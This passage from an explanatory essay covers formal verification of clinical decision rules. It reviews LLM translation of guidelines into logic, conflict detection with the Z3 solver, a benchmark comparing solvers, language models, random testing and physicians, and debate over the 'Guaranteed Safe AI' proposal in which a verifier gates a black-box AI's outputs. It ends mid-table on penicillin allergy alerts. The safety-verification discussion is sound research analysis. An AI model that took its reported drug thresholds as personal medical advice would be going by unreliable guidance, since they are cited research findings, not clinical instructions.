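This rule applies to everyone with heart failure, so it wrongly allows the drug for a patient with type 1 diabetes, in whom these drugs carry a serious risk of ketoacidosis. If the sentence had been a contraindication, losing the heading would have made the rule wrongly block the drug for people the guideline doesn't exclude. Z3 accepts either version because neither contains a logical error.

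The rarer errors can be just as dangerous. Some distort a condition, for example by reversing an inequality, which would turn "eGFR below 30" into "eGFR above 30". Others give the wrong action, such as translating "should be considered" as RECOMMEND.

The true error rate could be higher than the audit suggests. The only auditor was not independent, and the audit covered only rules that the pipeline had produced, so it missed any recommendations that the extraction step had discarded.

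### Other measurements of translation

In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to translate cancer guidelines from NICE, the body that writes national guidelines for England and Wales. Three clinicians rated 54.8% of the lung cancer translations correct. This is well below 80.1%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the clinicians also had a category for recommendations that produced no rule, which Xie and Du's audit left out. The pancreatic cancer translations were rated higher, perhaps partly because the worked examples in the prompt came from those guidelines.

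Gupta and colleagues also split the work into steps (terms, then predicates, then rules), but this did not clearly improve accuracy. When the model wrote the lung cancer rules in a single step, clinicians rated 58.2% of them correct, and the difference from the stepwise result could have been due to chance.

Omission was again the most common error. The model dropped the word "urgent" from some recommendations and shortened surveillance for pancreatic cancer to "surveillance". It also had trouble representing the order of events. One recommendation calls for a CT scan before doctors drain the bile duct, but the model never represented the drainage as a separate step.

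The examples in the prompt contain mistakes. NICE advises doctors to consider an urgent scan for people "aged 60 and over" with weight loss and one of several other symptoms. The prompt encodes the age as X>60, which excludes a patient who is exactly 60, and changes "weight loss" to "unexplained weight loss". The paper prints a rule from the model's output that has both details right. In another example, doctors should not use endoscopic ultrasound "to detect pancreatic cancer" in people with hereditary pancreatitis. The encoded version leaves out the purpose, so it forbids the examination for any reason.

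Correct rules can still give wrong answers if they run on incomplete data. The logic language that Gupta and colleagues used treats any fact missing from the patient's data as false. One of their rules offers a particular CT scan to people with pancreatic abnormalities but no jaundice. If nobody recorded whether the patient had jaundice, the rule still offers the scan. On 20 test cases written by oncologists, the system missed almost a quarter of the recommendations it should have made. The researchers attribute most of the errors to the model missing or adding patient facts when it read the case, and fewer to the rules themselves.

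Newer models may well translate better. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 draft executable rules from guidelines and published decision trees. Their method keeps section headings and keeps eligibility notes attached to the treatments they qualify, which is the obvious way to avoid losing context. The researchers then corrected the drafts using structural checks, test cases and their own review. They do not report how many drafts needed correcting, so we can't tell from the paper how much the newer models have improved.

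The pipeline in *MedGuideX* (2026) turns each recommendation into a decision tree and the tree into a Python function. It then automatically checks that the function runs and agrees with the tree. These checks would miss a condition left out of the tree, because they don't compare the function with the original recommendation.

Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, asked models for rules to triage COVID-19 patients without giving them a guideline to translate. They compared the results with rules that senior clinicians had written for a system used in two hospitals. Across 3,277 assessments of 109 patients, average agreement ranged from 32% to 82%, depending on the model and the prompt. The models are old by now, and the study measured how closely they could guess the clinicians' rules, not how well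 they could translate a guideline. Still, the results are a reason to be wary when a model fills a gap in a guideline from its own knowledge.

### Three kinds of conflict

Xie and Du corrected the translation errors by hand before they analysed the guidelines for conflicts. Z3 then compared the rules in pairs. Two rules clash if one allows a drug and the other prohibits it, but the clash matters only if some patient can meet the conditions of both. Let P₁ be the set of patients covered by one rule and P₂ the set covered by the other. The paper distinguishes three cases:

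- **Intrinsic conflict**, P₁ = P₂. The rules cover exactly the same patients. For people on dialysis or with an eGFR below 15, one rule continues the SGLT2 inhibitor and another stops it.
- **Implication conflict**, P₁ ⊂ P₂. Every patient covered by the narrower rule is also covered by the broader one, as when a drug is recommended in diabetes but prohibited in diabetes with severe kidney disease.
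- **Local conflict**, P₁ ∩ P₂ ≠ ∅, with neither set inside the other. The rules clash only for patients who have both conditions.

The main example in the paper is a local conflict between the kidney rule above and a rule about low blood pressure that causes symptoms:

C₁: T2DM ∧ CKD ∧ 30 ≤ eGFR ≤ 45 → Recommend(SGLT2 inhibitor)

C₂: Symptomatic hypotension → Contraindicate(SGLT2 inhibitor)

If C₁ and C₂ stand for the conditions before the arrows, Z3 needs three searches to classify the pair:

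| Search | A patient who satisfies it |
|---|---|
| C₁ ∧ C₂ | Type 2 diabetes, kidney disease, eGFR 38, dizzy from low blood pressure |
| C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ | The same patient with normal blood pressure |
| ¬C₁ ∧ C₂ | Someone without diabetes who is dizzy from low blood pressure |

The first search shows that the sets overlap, and the other two show that neither contains the other. For the patient with an eGFR of 38, one rule makes "allow" true and the other makes "prohibit" true. Under the encoding, they cannot both be true of the same drug, so no decision about the drug satisfies both rules.

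Z3 found 2,442 local conflicts, 115 implication conflicts and 37 intrinsic ones. Local conflicts therefore make up 94.1% of the total, although the abstract gives 90.6%. Xie and Du conclude that single-disease guidelines are structurally inadequate for patients with several diseases.

That conclusion goes further than the count supports. Rules about different diseases nearly always overlap, because nothing in the formulas rules out a patient having both. Sixty recommendations for a drug and forty contraindications to it could produce 2,400 local conflicts even if no guideline author made a mistake. A doctor would probably read many of these pairs as a recommendation with an exception, such as giving the drug to patients with a certain kidney disease unless their blood pressure is too low. The count also gives combinations that doctors see every week the same weight as ones they may never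 see.

Some of the implication conflicts are pairs of compatible rules. In the paper's example, one rule contraindicates metformin when eGFR is below 30 and the other advises avoiding it below 45. A doctor can obey both by not prescribing metformin. Under the paper's formal definitions, this is a "disagreement", a difference in strength, but its table counts it among the conflicts.

Whether two recommendations conflict also depends on how precisely each one defines its patients and treatments. *A Computational Method for Systematic Comparison of Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2026) compared two national guidelines on the same disease and found that few recommendations were directly comparable. Aligning the definitions made it easier to tell whether two recommendations covered the same clinical situation. A translation that drops a heading loses this precision and makes the rule broader, so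 it overlaps with rules that the original did not.

### Detection with and without a solver

Xie and Du also tested whether language models could find the conflicts without a solver. Their benchmark has 226 pairs of rules, of which 97 conflict, 69 are redundant and 60 are unrelated. They scored each system by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that conflict) with recall (the share of conflicting pairs that the system flags).

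| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline with Z3 | 0.826 | 0.898 | 0.861 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.750 | 0.186 | 0.298 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.727 | 0.082 | 0.148 |

GPT-5 found 18 of the 97 conflicts, while the pipeline found about 87, even when no one corrected its translation errors. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the most informative comparison because the pipeline uses the same model for its translations. Having the model write formulas and using Z3 to compare them raised F1 from 0.148 to 0.861.

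The test favours the pipeline, though. Xie and Du built the benchmark from the pipeline's output, which clinical experts then corrected, so it could not include conflicts involving recommendations that the pipeline never extracted. The paper's definitions also decide what counts as a conflict, so a model that reasonably reads a contraindication as an exception to a recommendation would lose marks. Only 20 of the 97 conflicts are local, the kind that dominates the full analysis, because the researchers reduced the share of common types to balance the set.

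The models tested on their own all date from 2025, and a newer model has since matched a solver on a related task. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about what current models can do on their own.

### What to do about a conflict

In the kidney example, the solver returns a description of a patient to whom both rules apply. The description doesn't include how much the drug would protect this patient's kidneys or how dangerous the low blood pressure is. Each rule may be right for the patients it was written for. Resolving the conflict requires medical knowledge that neither formula contains.

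The simplest method is a fixed order of precedence among rules. If prohibitions always override recommendations, the patient with low blood pressure does not get the drug. This is cautious, but it treats every contraindication as absolute. Another method is to prefer the more specific rule, which works for implication conflicts but not for local ones, where neither rule is more specific. A third is to prefer the newer guideline. This would help with some of the kidney thresholds, because older guidelines often rule out SGLT2 inhibitors below an eGFR of 30, while newer ones allow them down to 25 or 20. But Xie and Du open their paper with two 2023 guidelines that contradict each other on empagliflozin for patients with an eGFR of 30 to 45.

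A program can give one rule precedence over another by checking it first. In the lung cancer rules of Lu and colleagues, a tumour that has not spread to distant organs counts as unresectable if it has reached certain distant lymph nodes, and as potentially resectable if it is large or invasive. A patient can meet both conditions, but the program checks the lymph node condition first, so this patient's tumour counts as unresectable. Anyone who reordered the checks without knowing this could change the patient's treatment.

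An exception writes the decision into the rule itself:

T2DM ∧ CKD ∧ 30 ≤ eGFR ≤ 45 ∧ ¬Symptomatic hypotension → Recommend(SGLT2 inhibitor)

Now no patient can satisfy the conditions of both rules, and Z3 will confirm this. Anyone who reads the rule can see the exception, which is an advantage over a hidden order. But each recommendation may need a long list of exceptions. The patient with kidney disease and low blood pressure also gets no recommendation, even though a doctor might be able to reduce another drug that lowers blood pressure and then start the SGLT2 inhibitor.

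Finding that kind of alternative means revising the whole treatment plan. Wilk, Michalowski and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Comorbid Diseases*, do this with constraint logic programming. They encode each guideline as a set of possible paths and use a solver to find a combination of treatments that follows one path through each. Medical experts also specify which combinations are dangerous and what to substitute when one arises.

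Their example is a patient with a blood clot in a deep vein and a hypertensive urgency, which is extremely high blood pressure that has not yet damaged any organs. The patient once reacted badly to heparin, the usual drug for clots, so the clot guideline calls for a different anticoagulant. But anticoagulants can cause bleeding in the brain when blood pressure is this high, so the experts have added a constraint:

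¬(Hypertensive urgency ∧ Alternative anticoagulant)

The solver finds no treatment that satisfies all the constraints. The program identifies the variables involved in the failure and finds a matching revision, which replaces the anticoagulant with a filter placed in a large vein to catch clots. It makes the change and reruns the solver, which now finds a solution consisting of the filter, blood pressure tablets and a follow-up visit to the family doctor. If no revision had worked, the program would have reported failure.

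The solver can rule out only the dangerous combinations on its list. All three interaction rules printed in the paper cover hypertensive urgency, but none covers hypertensive emergency, in which organs are already being damaged. As printed, the rules would let a patient with hypertensive emergency receive an anticoagulant without warning, although the risk of bleeding is presumably at least as great. The example is only an illustration, but a real list could have the same kind of gap, and the solver would still report the therapy as safe.

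This version also handles only two guidelines at a time and cannot change doses. *Using First-Order Logic to Represent Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Michalowski, Wilk and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that can change doses. For a patient with an ulcer who has had a suspected minor stroke, the program can replace aspirin with clopidogrel. If the patient is also taking dipyridamole, it instead adds a drug that protects the stomach and cuts the aspirin dose by 50 milligrams. *Comprehensive mitigation framework for concurrent application of multiple clinical practice guidelines* (Wilk, Michalowski and colleagues, 2017) describes a later version that handles more than two guidelines and takes the patient's preferences into account. Its case study covers patients with kidney disease, high blood pressure and an irregular heartbeat.

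The remaining option is to refer the conflict to people. Guideline panels can settle some conflicts in advance. *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items* (2026) describes how a language model can help turn disagreements between guidelines on penile cancer into questions for a Delphi process, in which experts vote over several rounds. This approach suits intrinsic conflicts because the SGLT2 guidelines contained only 37 of them, and each is a real disagreement about the same patients.

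No panel is likely to vote on 2,442 local conflicts, and the right way to resolve one often depends on the patient. *Monitoring Hybrid Process Specifications with Conflict Management* (2021) describes software that follows a patient's treatment under several guidelines and reports conflicts as they arise. In its example, an ulcer guideline calls for amoxicillin after a positive test for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, while a blood clot guideline offers an anticoagulant as one of three treatments. A separate constraint rules out combining the two drugs. The doctor learns of the conflict while there is still a choice of treatment, and may decide to treat the clot mechanically instead.

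## Proof compared with testing, model review and physicians on 832 rule sets

A hospital that has chosen a set of rules still has to check that they behave as intended. It could use a solver, run the rules on a thousand invented patients, have a language model review the rules, or ask a few doctors to read them. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) compared these four methods. Its authors work for Waymark, an American organisation that provides free medical and social services to patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

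Their benchmark, CIV-Bench, has 832 synthetic rule sets, each paired with a safety property it should satisfy. The researchers planted a violation in 612 of them and left the other 220 sound. Most of the rule sets cover eight areas of care, including triage, drug safety, mental health and unmet social needs. The rest form a "stress tier" of deliberately hard cases, such as one dangerous exception hidden among many irrelevant rules.

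To build an answer key that didn't depend on the solver, the researchers ran every possible input for rules about a single visit and followed every reachable sequence of events for rules that span several visits.

### From rules to formulas

In some of these rule sets, as in the lung cancer rules of Lu and colleagues, the first rule that fits the patient decides. Here is an invented example about ibuprofen:

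1. If the patient has severe pain and paracetamol has failed, recommend ibuprofen.
2. If the patient takes an anticoagulant, do not recommend ibuprofen.
3. If the patient has severe pain, recommend ibuprofen.
4. Otherwise, do not recommend ibuprofen.

Let P stand for severe pain, F for failed paracetamol and A for an anticoagulant. The verifier turns the list into one nested expression:

Ibuprofen = if P ∧ F then yes, else if A then no, else if P then yes, else no

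The simplest kind of property is an invariant, a condition that must hold for every input. Here it is A → ¬Ibuprofen, since ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in people who take anticoagulants. Z3 searches for a patient who satisfies A ∧ Ibuprofen and finds one with A, P and F all true. Rule 2 is correct, but rule 1 is applied first. One of the counterexamples in the paper has the same cause. Moving rule 2 to the top fixes the problem, because the expression then begins "if A then no", so Z3 finds no such patient.

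Mutual exclusion means that two recommendations must never be given to the same patient, such as two drugs that are dangerous in combination. The solver searches for a patient who would get both.

Monotonicity is less obvious. CIV-Bench uses it for the principle that missing data must not lower a patient's urgency. Suppose a triage rule marks patients as urgent if their oxygen saturation is below 92% and as routine otherwise. A patient whose oxygen nobody has measured doesn't meet the first condition, so the rule calls them routine. To find this, the solver needs two copies of the rules and two patients, x and x′, who are identical except that the oxygen reading is known for x and unknown for x′. It then searches for a pair that satisfies:

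Urgency(x′) < Urgency(x)

A patient with an oxygen reading of 88%, paired with the same patient without a reading, is a counterexample to the property. But to satisfy the property, the rules must treat a missing reading at least as seriously as the worst possible one, so a clinic that rarely measures oxygen would have to mark nearly everyone as urgent.

Other properties concern obligations that last over several visits. Suppose a patient mentions at one visit that they can't afford food. The software should keep this need open until someone resolves it, but a clean-up rule closes any task that has stayed open for four visits. No single visit looks wrong. The verifier therefore describes the patient's file as a state s that changes with each event, and chains the changes together:

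Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Dropped(sₖ)

A need is "dropped" if someone documented it and nobody resolved it, but the file no longer shows it as open. If the solver can satisfy this formula, the values it returns describe a history of visits that ends with a dropped need. This method, called bounded model checking, searches histories up to a fixed length.

To cover longer histories, the verifier tries to prove by k-induction that any k correct states in a row must be followed by another correct state. If the proof succeeds and the first k states are also correct, no history of any length can drop the need. The attempt has a time limit, and a verifier that runs out of time should return "unknown".

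### What each method found

| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Wrong verdicts | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver (Z3) | 612 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.5 | 612 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 602 | 11 | 17 | 30.2 |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 0 | 43 | 0.004 |

The researchers predicted that the solver would find more violations than the other automated methods, but GPT-5.5 found at least as many. The solver would take under three seconds to check the whole benchmark, while GPT-5.5 would take about 80 minutes if it checked the items one at a time.

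Qwen3-8B, a small open model, passed 6 faulty rule sets as safe and rejected 11 sound ones. Those 6 passes leave four of its ten missed violations unexplained. All 17 wrong verdicts were in the stress tier. In the eight realistic areas of care, the model found all 528 violations and raised no false alarms. A hospital with ordinary rules might therefore see no difference between the small model and the large one until it wrote an unusually complex rule set.

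Random testing missed 43 violations, 16 in the stress tier and 27 in realistic long-term care, where a need, a preference or a treatment disappears only after a particular sequence of visits.

The paper also breaks the results down by depth, which is roughly how many things must coincide before the violation appears. These can be conditions within one visit, successive visits, or steps in a calculation.

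| Depth | Solver | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3-8B | 1,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 95.2% | 56.5% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 85.7% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 85.7% | 50.0% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 78.6% | 35.7% |

### Why a thousand tests are not enough

If a random patient exposes a violation with probability p, the chance that 1,000 independent tests all miss it is:

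(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

Suppose a violation requires six independent conditions, and a random patient meets each with a chance of 1 in 4. The probability that a random patient meets all six is p = (1/4)⁶ = 1/4096, and the tests miss the violation about 78% of the time. With four such conditions, p is 1/256 and the tests miss it about 2% of the time. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes about 12,300 tests for six conditions and about 50 million for twelve.

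The value of p depends on how likely each condition is to be met, as well as on depth. Eight yes-or-no conditions, each with a 1 in 2 chance of being met, also give 1/256. Something like this may be why random testing found every violation at depth 8. The researchers attribute that jump to a different mix of items. The percentages suggest that each of the three greatest depths had only 14 violations, so the results at those depths are rough.

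The paper treats random testing as current practice, which seems a little unfair to testers. A competent tester would choose patients just above and just below each threshold and try the combinations that looked dangerous. This would help most with single-visit rules and less with a history of six visits, where the tester has to suspect the right sequence in advance.

Rule sets this small can also be checked much more simply by testing every input, which is itself a proof. The researchers produced their answer key this way, so the benchmark can't include the large rule sets that need a solver. CIV-Bench therefore shows that the solver gives correct answers on small problems, but not how well it would work on the rules of a whole hospital, which would be larger and might involve continuous doses and time intervals.

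### Three physicians

Three board-certified physicians independently reviewed 30 of the rule sets, 20 with violations and 10 without. By majority vote, they found 16 of the 20 violations and raised one false alarm. On the same 30 rule sets, random testing found 18 violations, and the solver and GPT-5.5 each found all 20. The physicians found every violation up to depth 3, three of the four at depth 4, and one of the four at depth 6.

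They also disagreed with each other a good deal. Fleiss' kappa was 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

With so few items, the exact figures don't mean much, but the pattern is believable. Tracing how six conditions interact is tedious work that doctors don't normally do. The physicians in the exercise were not asked whether the rules were good medicine, which is the judgment a hospital really needs from them. A committee that approves a rule set after reading it has probably checked the individual rules better than their combinations.

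### Whether proof is a different kind of evidence

GPT-5.5 found everything the solver found, so detection alone is no reason to prefer the solver. The researchers argue that the two still provide different kinds of evidence, because even an accurate verdict from a model comes without a proof. They expect this to hold for better models too.

The argument is weakest for the 612 faulty rule sets. GPT-5.5 gave a counterexample for each, and all of them broke the property when the researchers ran them. A counterexample confirmed this way shows that the rules give a patient the wrong drug, regardless of who found it.

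The argument for proof is much stronger for the 220 sound rule sets, because no single patient can be run to confirm GPT-5.5's answer that no counterexample exists. Trusting that answer means relying on the model's track record, which a proof doesn't require. GPT-5.5 detected all 612 violations, but that result is still compatible with missing about six in a thousand, and it applies only to rule sets like these.

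The guarantee does depend on the verifier, however. During the evaluation, the researchers found that their program had reported a solver timeout as "holds", and so had declared a rule set safe without proving it. They caught the bug by comparing verdicts with the answer key, which a hospital wouldn't have. The paper's statement that the method gives no wrong verdicts "by construction" is therefore too strong. The guarantee also requires a correct translation of the rules into formulas, which the researchers describe as trusted code.

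Some solvers can produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a small separate program can check. Requiring one would have exposed the timeout, since an unfinished proof has no certificate, but it would not expose a mistranslated rule. A language model can also write proofs for a checker, so the useful distinction is whether an answer can be checked independently.

The solver takes three milliseconds, so it is worth running regardless of a model's verdict on the rules. But the test was easier for both the solver and the model because they received finished rules and precisely stated properties, which a hospital would have to write first. The solver also can't handle free-text inputs. The researchers didn't test the safety filters that companies put around medical chatbots, so GPT-5.5 stands in for them, and it probably performs better than they would.

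### A stroke rule without its diastolic limit

All the results so far come from rules the team invented. The team also planted the faults and built the verifier, and a physician coauthor wrote the safety properties. Waymark could also benefit from a way to vouch for software that manages care, although the researchers have released the benchmark and code for others to rerun. To try the method on rules from elsewhere, they encoded parts of three published guidelines, proved that each encoding met its safety property, and then introduced a plausible copying error into each.

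In a guideline on fever in babies aged 8 to 60 days, the error left out a blood count, and the solver found a case in which the rules would send a 22-day-old home despite a high count. This encoding has only 1,696 combinations of age and test results, so a short loop could have checked them all. In a guideline on severe high blood pressure in pregnancy, the error changed an "or" to an "and", so a patient with only one of the two pressures in the severe range would go untreated.

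The third is an American guideline on ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks an artery in the brain. The drug alteplase can dissolve the clot but can also cause bleeding in the brain, and high blood pressure adds to that danger. As the researchers encoded it, the guideline rules out alteplase if there is already bleeding inside the skull, if systolic pressure (when the heart contracts) is 185 mmHg or higher, or if diastolic pressure (between beats) is 110 mmHg or higher.

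Let s and d be the two pressures, H bleeding inside the skull, and E a patient who is otherwise eligible. In simplified form, the correct rule is:

Alteplase = E ∧ ¬(s ≥ 185 ∨ d ≥ 110 ∨ H)

The property to prove is:

(s ≥ 185 ∨ d ≥ 110 ∨ H) → ¬Alteplase

The solver looks for a patient who has one of the three dangers and still gets alteplase. Under the correct rule, the patient would need to have at least one danger and none of them, so the search fails and the property holds. The faulty encoding leaves out the diastolic limit:

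Alteplase = E ∧ ¬(s ≥ 185 ∨ H)

Now the search becomes:

(s ≥ 185 ∨ d ≥ 110 ∨ H) ∧ E ∧ s < 185 ∧ ¬H

The last two conditions exclude a high systolic pressure and bleeding, which leaves d ≥ 110. A patient with a blood pressure of 170/115 and no bleeding satisfies the formula, and the program would recommend alteplase for that patient.

The check works because the property contains the limit that is missing from the rule. If the same programmer had written both and left out the diastolic pressure each time, the property would be (s ≥ 185 ∨ H) → ¬Alteplase, the faulty rule would satisfy it, and the solver would correctly report a proof. For a rule this simple, verification amounts to comparing two copies of the same sentence, so different people should write them, preferably without seeing each other's work.

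Both copies can also repeat a mistake in the source. The *2018 Korean society of hypertension guidelines for the management of hypertension* recommend lowering blood pressure below 185/110 before giving a clot-dissolving drug. *The 2022 focused update of the 2018 Korean Hypertension Society Guidelines* gives the limit as 185/100. It keeps 185/110 for mechanical removal of the clot, so the new figure is probably a misprint. A careful programmer working from the 2022 text would encode 100, and the solver would confirm that the program enforces it. A patient with a pressure of 175/105 would then wait for treatment that the 2018 version allows.

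The stroke encoding has another gap, even without the planted error. *Blood Pressure Management Following Large Vessel Occlusion Strokes*, a review, summarises the same American guideline as telling doctors to lower the pressure below 185/110 before treatment. *Blood pressure management in stroke*, a comparison of newer guidelines, reports similar advice in the American, European and Japanese ones. A high reading is therefore a reason to treat the blood pressure and measure it again. A program that simply withholds alteplase satisfies the property for every patient, including those who could have had the drug half an hour later. Catching this would require a property that spans several steps, such as "an otherwise eligible patient with high blood pressure gets treatment for it and then a new check".

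The blood pressure limit also changes once treatment starts. The *2025 update to European Stroke Organisation (ESO) guideline on blood pressure management* recommends staying below 185/110 before the first dose and below 180/105 during treatment and for the next 24 hours. It rates the evidence for both limits as low-certainty, so doctors don't know that a reading of 184 is safe, even though the solver treats 185 as an exact cutoff.

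### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Some AI researchers want guarantees about what happens to people, beyond guarantees about what a program recommends. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of safety-critical AI should have to provide one, using three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
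- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

The AI itself can remain a black box if nothing it produces takes effect without passing the verifier.

CIV-Bench presents itself as an instance of this design, but it has hardly any world model. Its alteplase property links a recorded blood pressure to a recommendation, and the formula does not include whether the patient bleeds. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only the relation between inputs and outputs. The physiological axioms in the Dutch diabetes work were a small world model.

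*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a far more ambitious medical example, an agent that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments, with a model of the human body as its world model. The agent's specification, to diagnose "precisely" and recommend effective treatments, still needs a formal definition.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that nobody will have such a model soon. In 2022, researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson also notes that engineers verified the Perseverance Mars lander's software, but the proof didn't cover a short circuit or the landing itself. By the same reasoning, a proof about the alteplase rule doesn't cover a badly fitted blood pressure cuff. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also considers the biology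 needed for such proofs far beyond the state of the art.

Nora Ammann, who contributed to the 2024 paper, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it errs on the side of caution. For example, to guarantee that a virus won't infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a whole body. Ammann admits that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

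Clinical thresholds rarely offer even that kind of guarantee, because patients with a pressure well below 185/110 can still bleed after alteplase. Software can, however, guarantee that it follows the threshold. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, defends a similarly modest arrangement in a comment on Ammann's reply. A safety board would decide which DNA sequences are harmless, and a DNA synthesis machine would provably make only those. With hard constraints in medicine, people likewise make the medical judgement and software enforces it. This removes the need for a complete model of the body, but the result depends on whether those people got the rule right.

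The main objection to relying on such proofs in medicine is that the specification may be wrong. CIV-Bench accepts this objection and calls specification error the "residual risk". Dalrymple and colleagues reply that nearly every approach to AI safety requires specifying the desired behavior, so the problem isn't unique to theirs. Ammann suggests several ways to reduce the risk, some of which work better than others for the stroke rule.

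One approach is to write a conservative specification that marks states the system must never enter. This works well for a machine that can safely do nothing, but with a stroke patient, withholding alteplase can cause disability and giving it can cause death. Another approach is to hand over to a simpler, trusted backup before the situation becomes unrecoverable. In a hospital the backup is usually a doctor, so this depends on one being available in time.

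Using AI to look for surprising consequences of a specification seems more promising. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest generating cases on which two candidate specifications differ. Given the two Korean limits, a solver would produce a case like the patient with a pressure of 175/105, and a stroke specialist could immediately say how to treat them. But this method requires a second specification to compare, and it wouldn't catch a mistake that every guideline had copied.

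Ammann's last point is that an explicit specification can be inspected. This is probably the best argument for putting clinical rules in a separate program. Noticing that "d ≥ 110" is missing from a one-line formula still takes someone who knows the stroke guideline and can read the formula, but nobody can find the same omission by looking at a language model's weights.

Ammann now directs Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency that grew out of these ideas. In its latest plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, so that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding tools that help people write and audit specifications. It is starting with cybersecurity, where software can be tested against attackers. Healthcare triage and medical-device controllers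 appear only in a list of possible applications.

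## The penicillin allergy rule that blocked cephalosporins

For years, most ordering systems warned doctors against giving cephalosporins to patients with a recorded penicillin allergy. The software worked as intended, and a solver could have proved that it flagged every such order. But the rule was based on a false belief about how often these patients react to cephalosporins, so the warnings led doctors to give many of them worse antibiotics.

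The cephalosporin family includes cefazolin, which surgical teams often inject before an operation to prevent infection, and cephalexin, which patients take by mouth. In the notation of the earlier penicillin rule, the warning is:

Cephalosporin(d) ∧ PenicillinLabel(p, t) → Warn(p, d, t)

PenicillinLabel is true if the patient's allergy list has any entry for penicillin, whatever the reaction was. Doctors call such an entry an allergy label. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, almost all electronic record systems carried this warning.

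The rule was usually a soft alert that clinicians could override, but Contagion, a magazine on infectious disease, reports that they often didn't because they feared lawsuits and misunderstood the risk. *Impact of silencing automated penicillin cross-reactivity alerts on perioperative antibiotic prescribing* (Durkin, Nordman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 92% of surgical patients without a penicillin allergy label received cefazolin, a cephalosporin, compared with 12% of those with one.

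### Where the 10% figure came from

Medical students learned that about 10% of patients allergic to penicillin would also react to a cephalosporin. The figure comes from reports from the 1960s and 1970s, some of them very small. *Outcome of preoperative cefazolin use for infection prophylaxis* lists a 1966 report in which 2 of 11 patients reacted to cephalothin, an early cephalosporin, and a 1978 report in which 3 of 74 reacted to cefazolin. A result of 2 in 11 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%.

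Early cephalosporins also contained traces of penicillin, and some of the patients who reacted to them were probably reacting to the penicillin. *Practical guide for evaluation and management of beta-lactam allergy*, a position statement from the Canadian allergy society, attributes the 10% figure mainly to this contamination.

A plausible theory also supported the figure. Penicillins and cephalosporins share a beta-lactam ring, and researchers assumed that the immune system reacted to it. Most allergists now think the immune system more often reacts to the R1 side chain, a group of atoms attached to the ring that varies among drugs. Ampicillin, a penicillin, has the same side chain as the cephalosporin cephalexin. Cefazolin, another cephalosporin, has a unique side chain.

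Current estimates depend on the drug and on how certain the penicillin allergy is. A meta-analysis of 77 studies, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, found cefazolin allergy in 0.6% of patients who reported a penicillin allergy and in 3% of those with an allergy confirmed by testing. The American *Sexually Transmitted Infections Treatment Guidelines, 2021* give a range of 1% to 8% for older cephalosporins and less than 1% for newer ones such as ceftriaxone. The rate may be higher for a few drugs. A review abstract on Medbullets, a study site for medical students, mentions one study with a rate of 27% for cefadroxil, whose side chain closely resembles ampicillin's. So 10% is far too high for cephalosporins as a whole, though it may not be for every drug in the family.

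### One region removed the warning and another kept it

Kaiser Permanente insures and treats about 9 million people in California. On 20 December 2017, its southern region removed the cephalosporin warning, while its northern region kept it. *Association Between Removal of a Warning Against Cephalosporin Use* (Macy, McCormick and colleagues, 2021) compared the year before the removal with the year after, using data on 4.2 million patients and 10.7 million courses of antibiotics.

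The table gives cephalosporins as a share of all antibiotic courses:

| Region and patients | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| South, penicillin label | 17.9% | 27.0% | +9.1 |
| South, no label | 25.8% | 26.4% | +0.6 |
| North, penicillin label | 15.3% | 16.2% | +0.9 |
| North, no label | 23.7% | 24.4% | +0.7 |

The rise of 9.1 points could have had other causes, such as a shortage of some other antibiotic. Southern patients without a label would have felt the effects of a shortage too, but they never triggered the warning, so their rise of 0.6 points can be subtracted. Doctors everywhere might also have been growing less worried about penicillin labels. The north shows how much that mattered, because labelled patients there gained only 0.2 points more than the others. What remains is the estimated effect of removing the warning:

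(9.1 − 0.6) − (0.9 − 0.7) = 8.3 points

Macy and colleagues also made the same comparison using odds instead of percentage points, adjusting for age, sex and race. The odds ratio was 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 1.38 to 1.56. They call this a 47% increase in use, but it is a 47% increase in the odds of use. The 8.3-point difference is easier to interpret.

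The extra cephalosporins mostly replaced second-choice drugs. Among labelled patients in the south, clindamycin fell from 13.7% to 11.4% of courses and quinolones from 12.8% to 10.5%.

For harms, the researchers calculated similar ratios, in which 1 means that labelled patients in the south fared no differently from what the comparison groups would predict:

| Outcome | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
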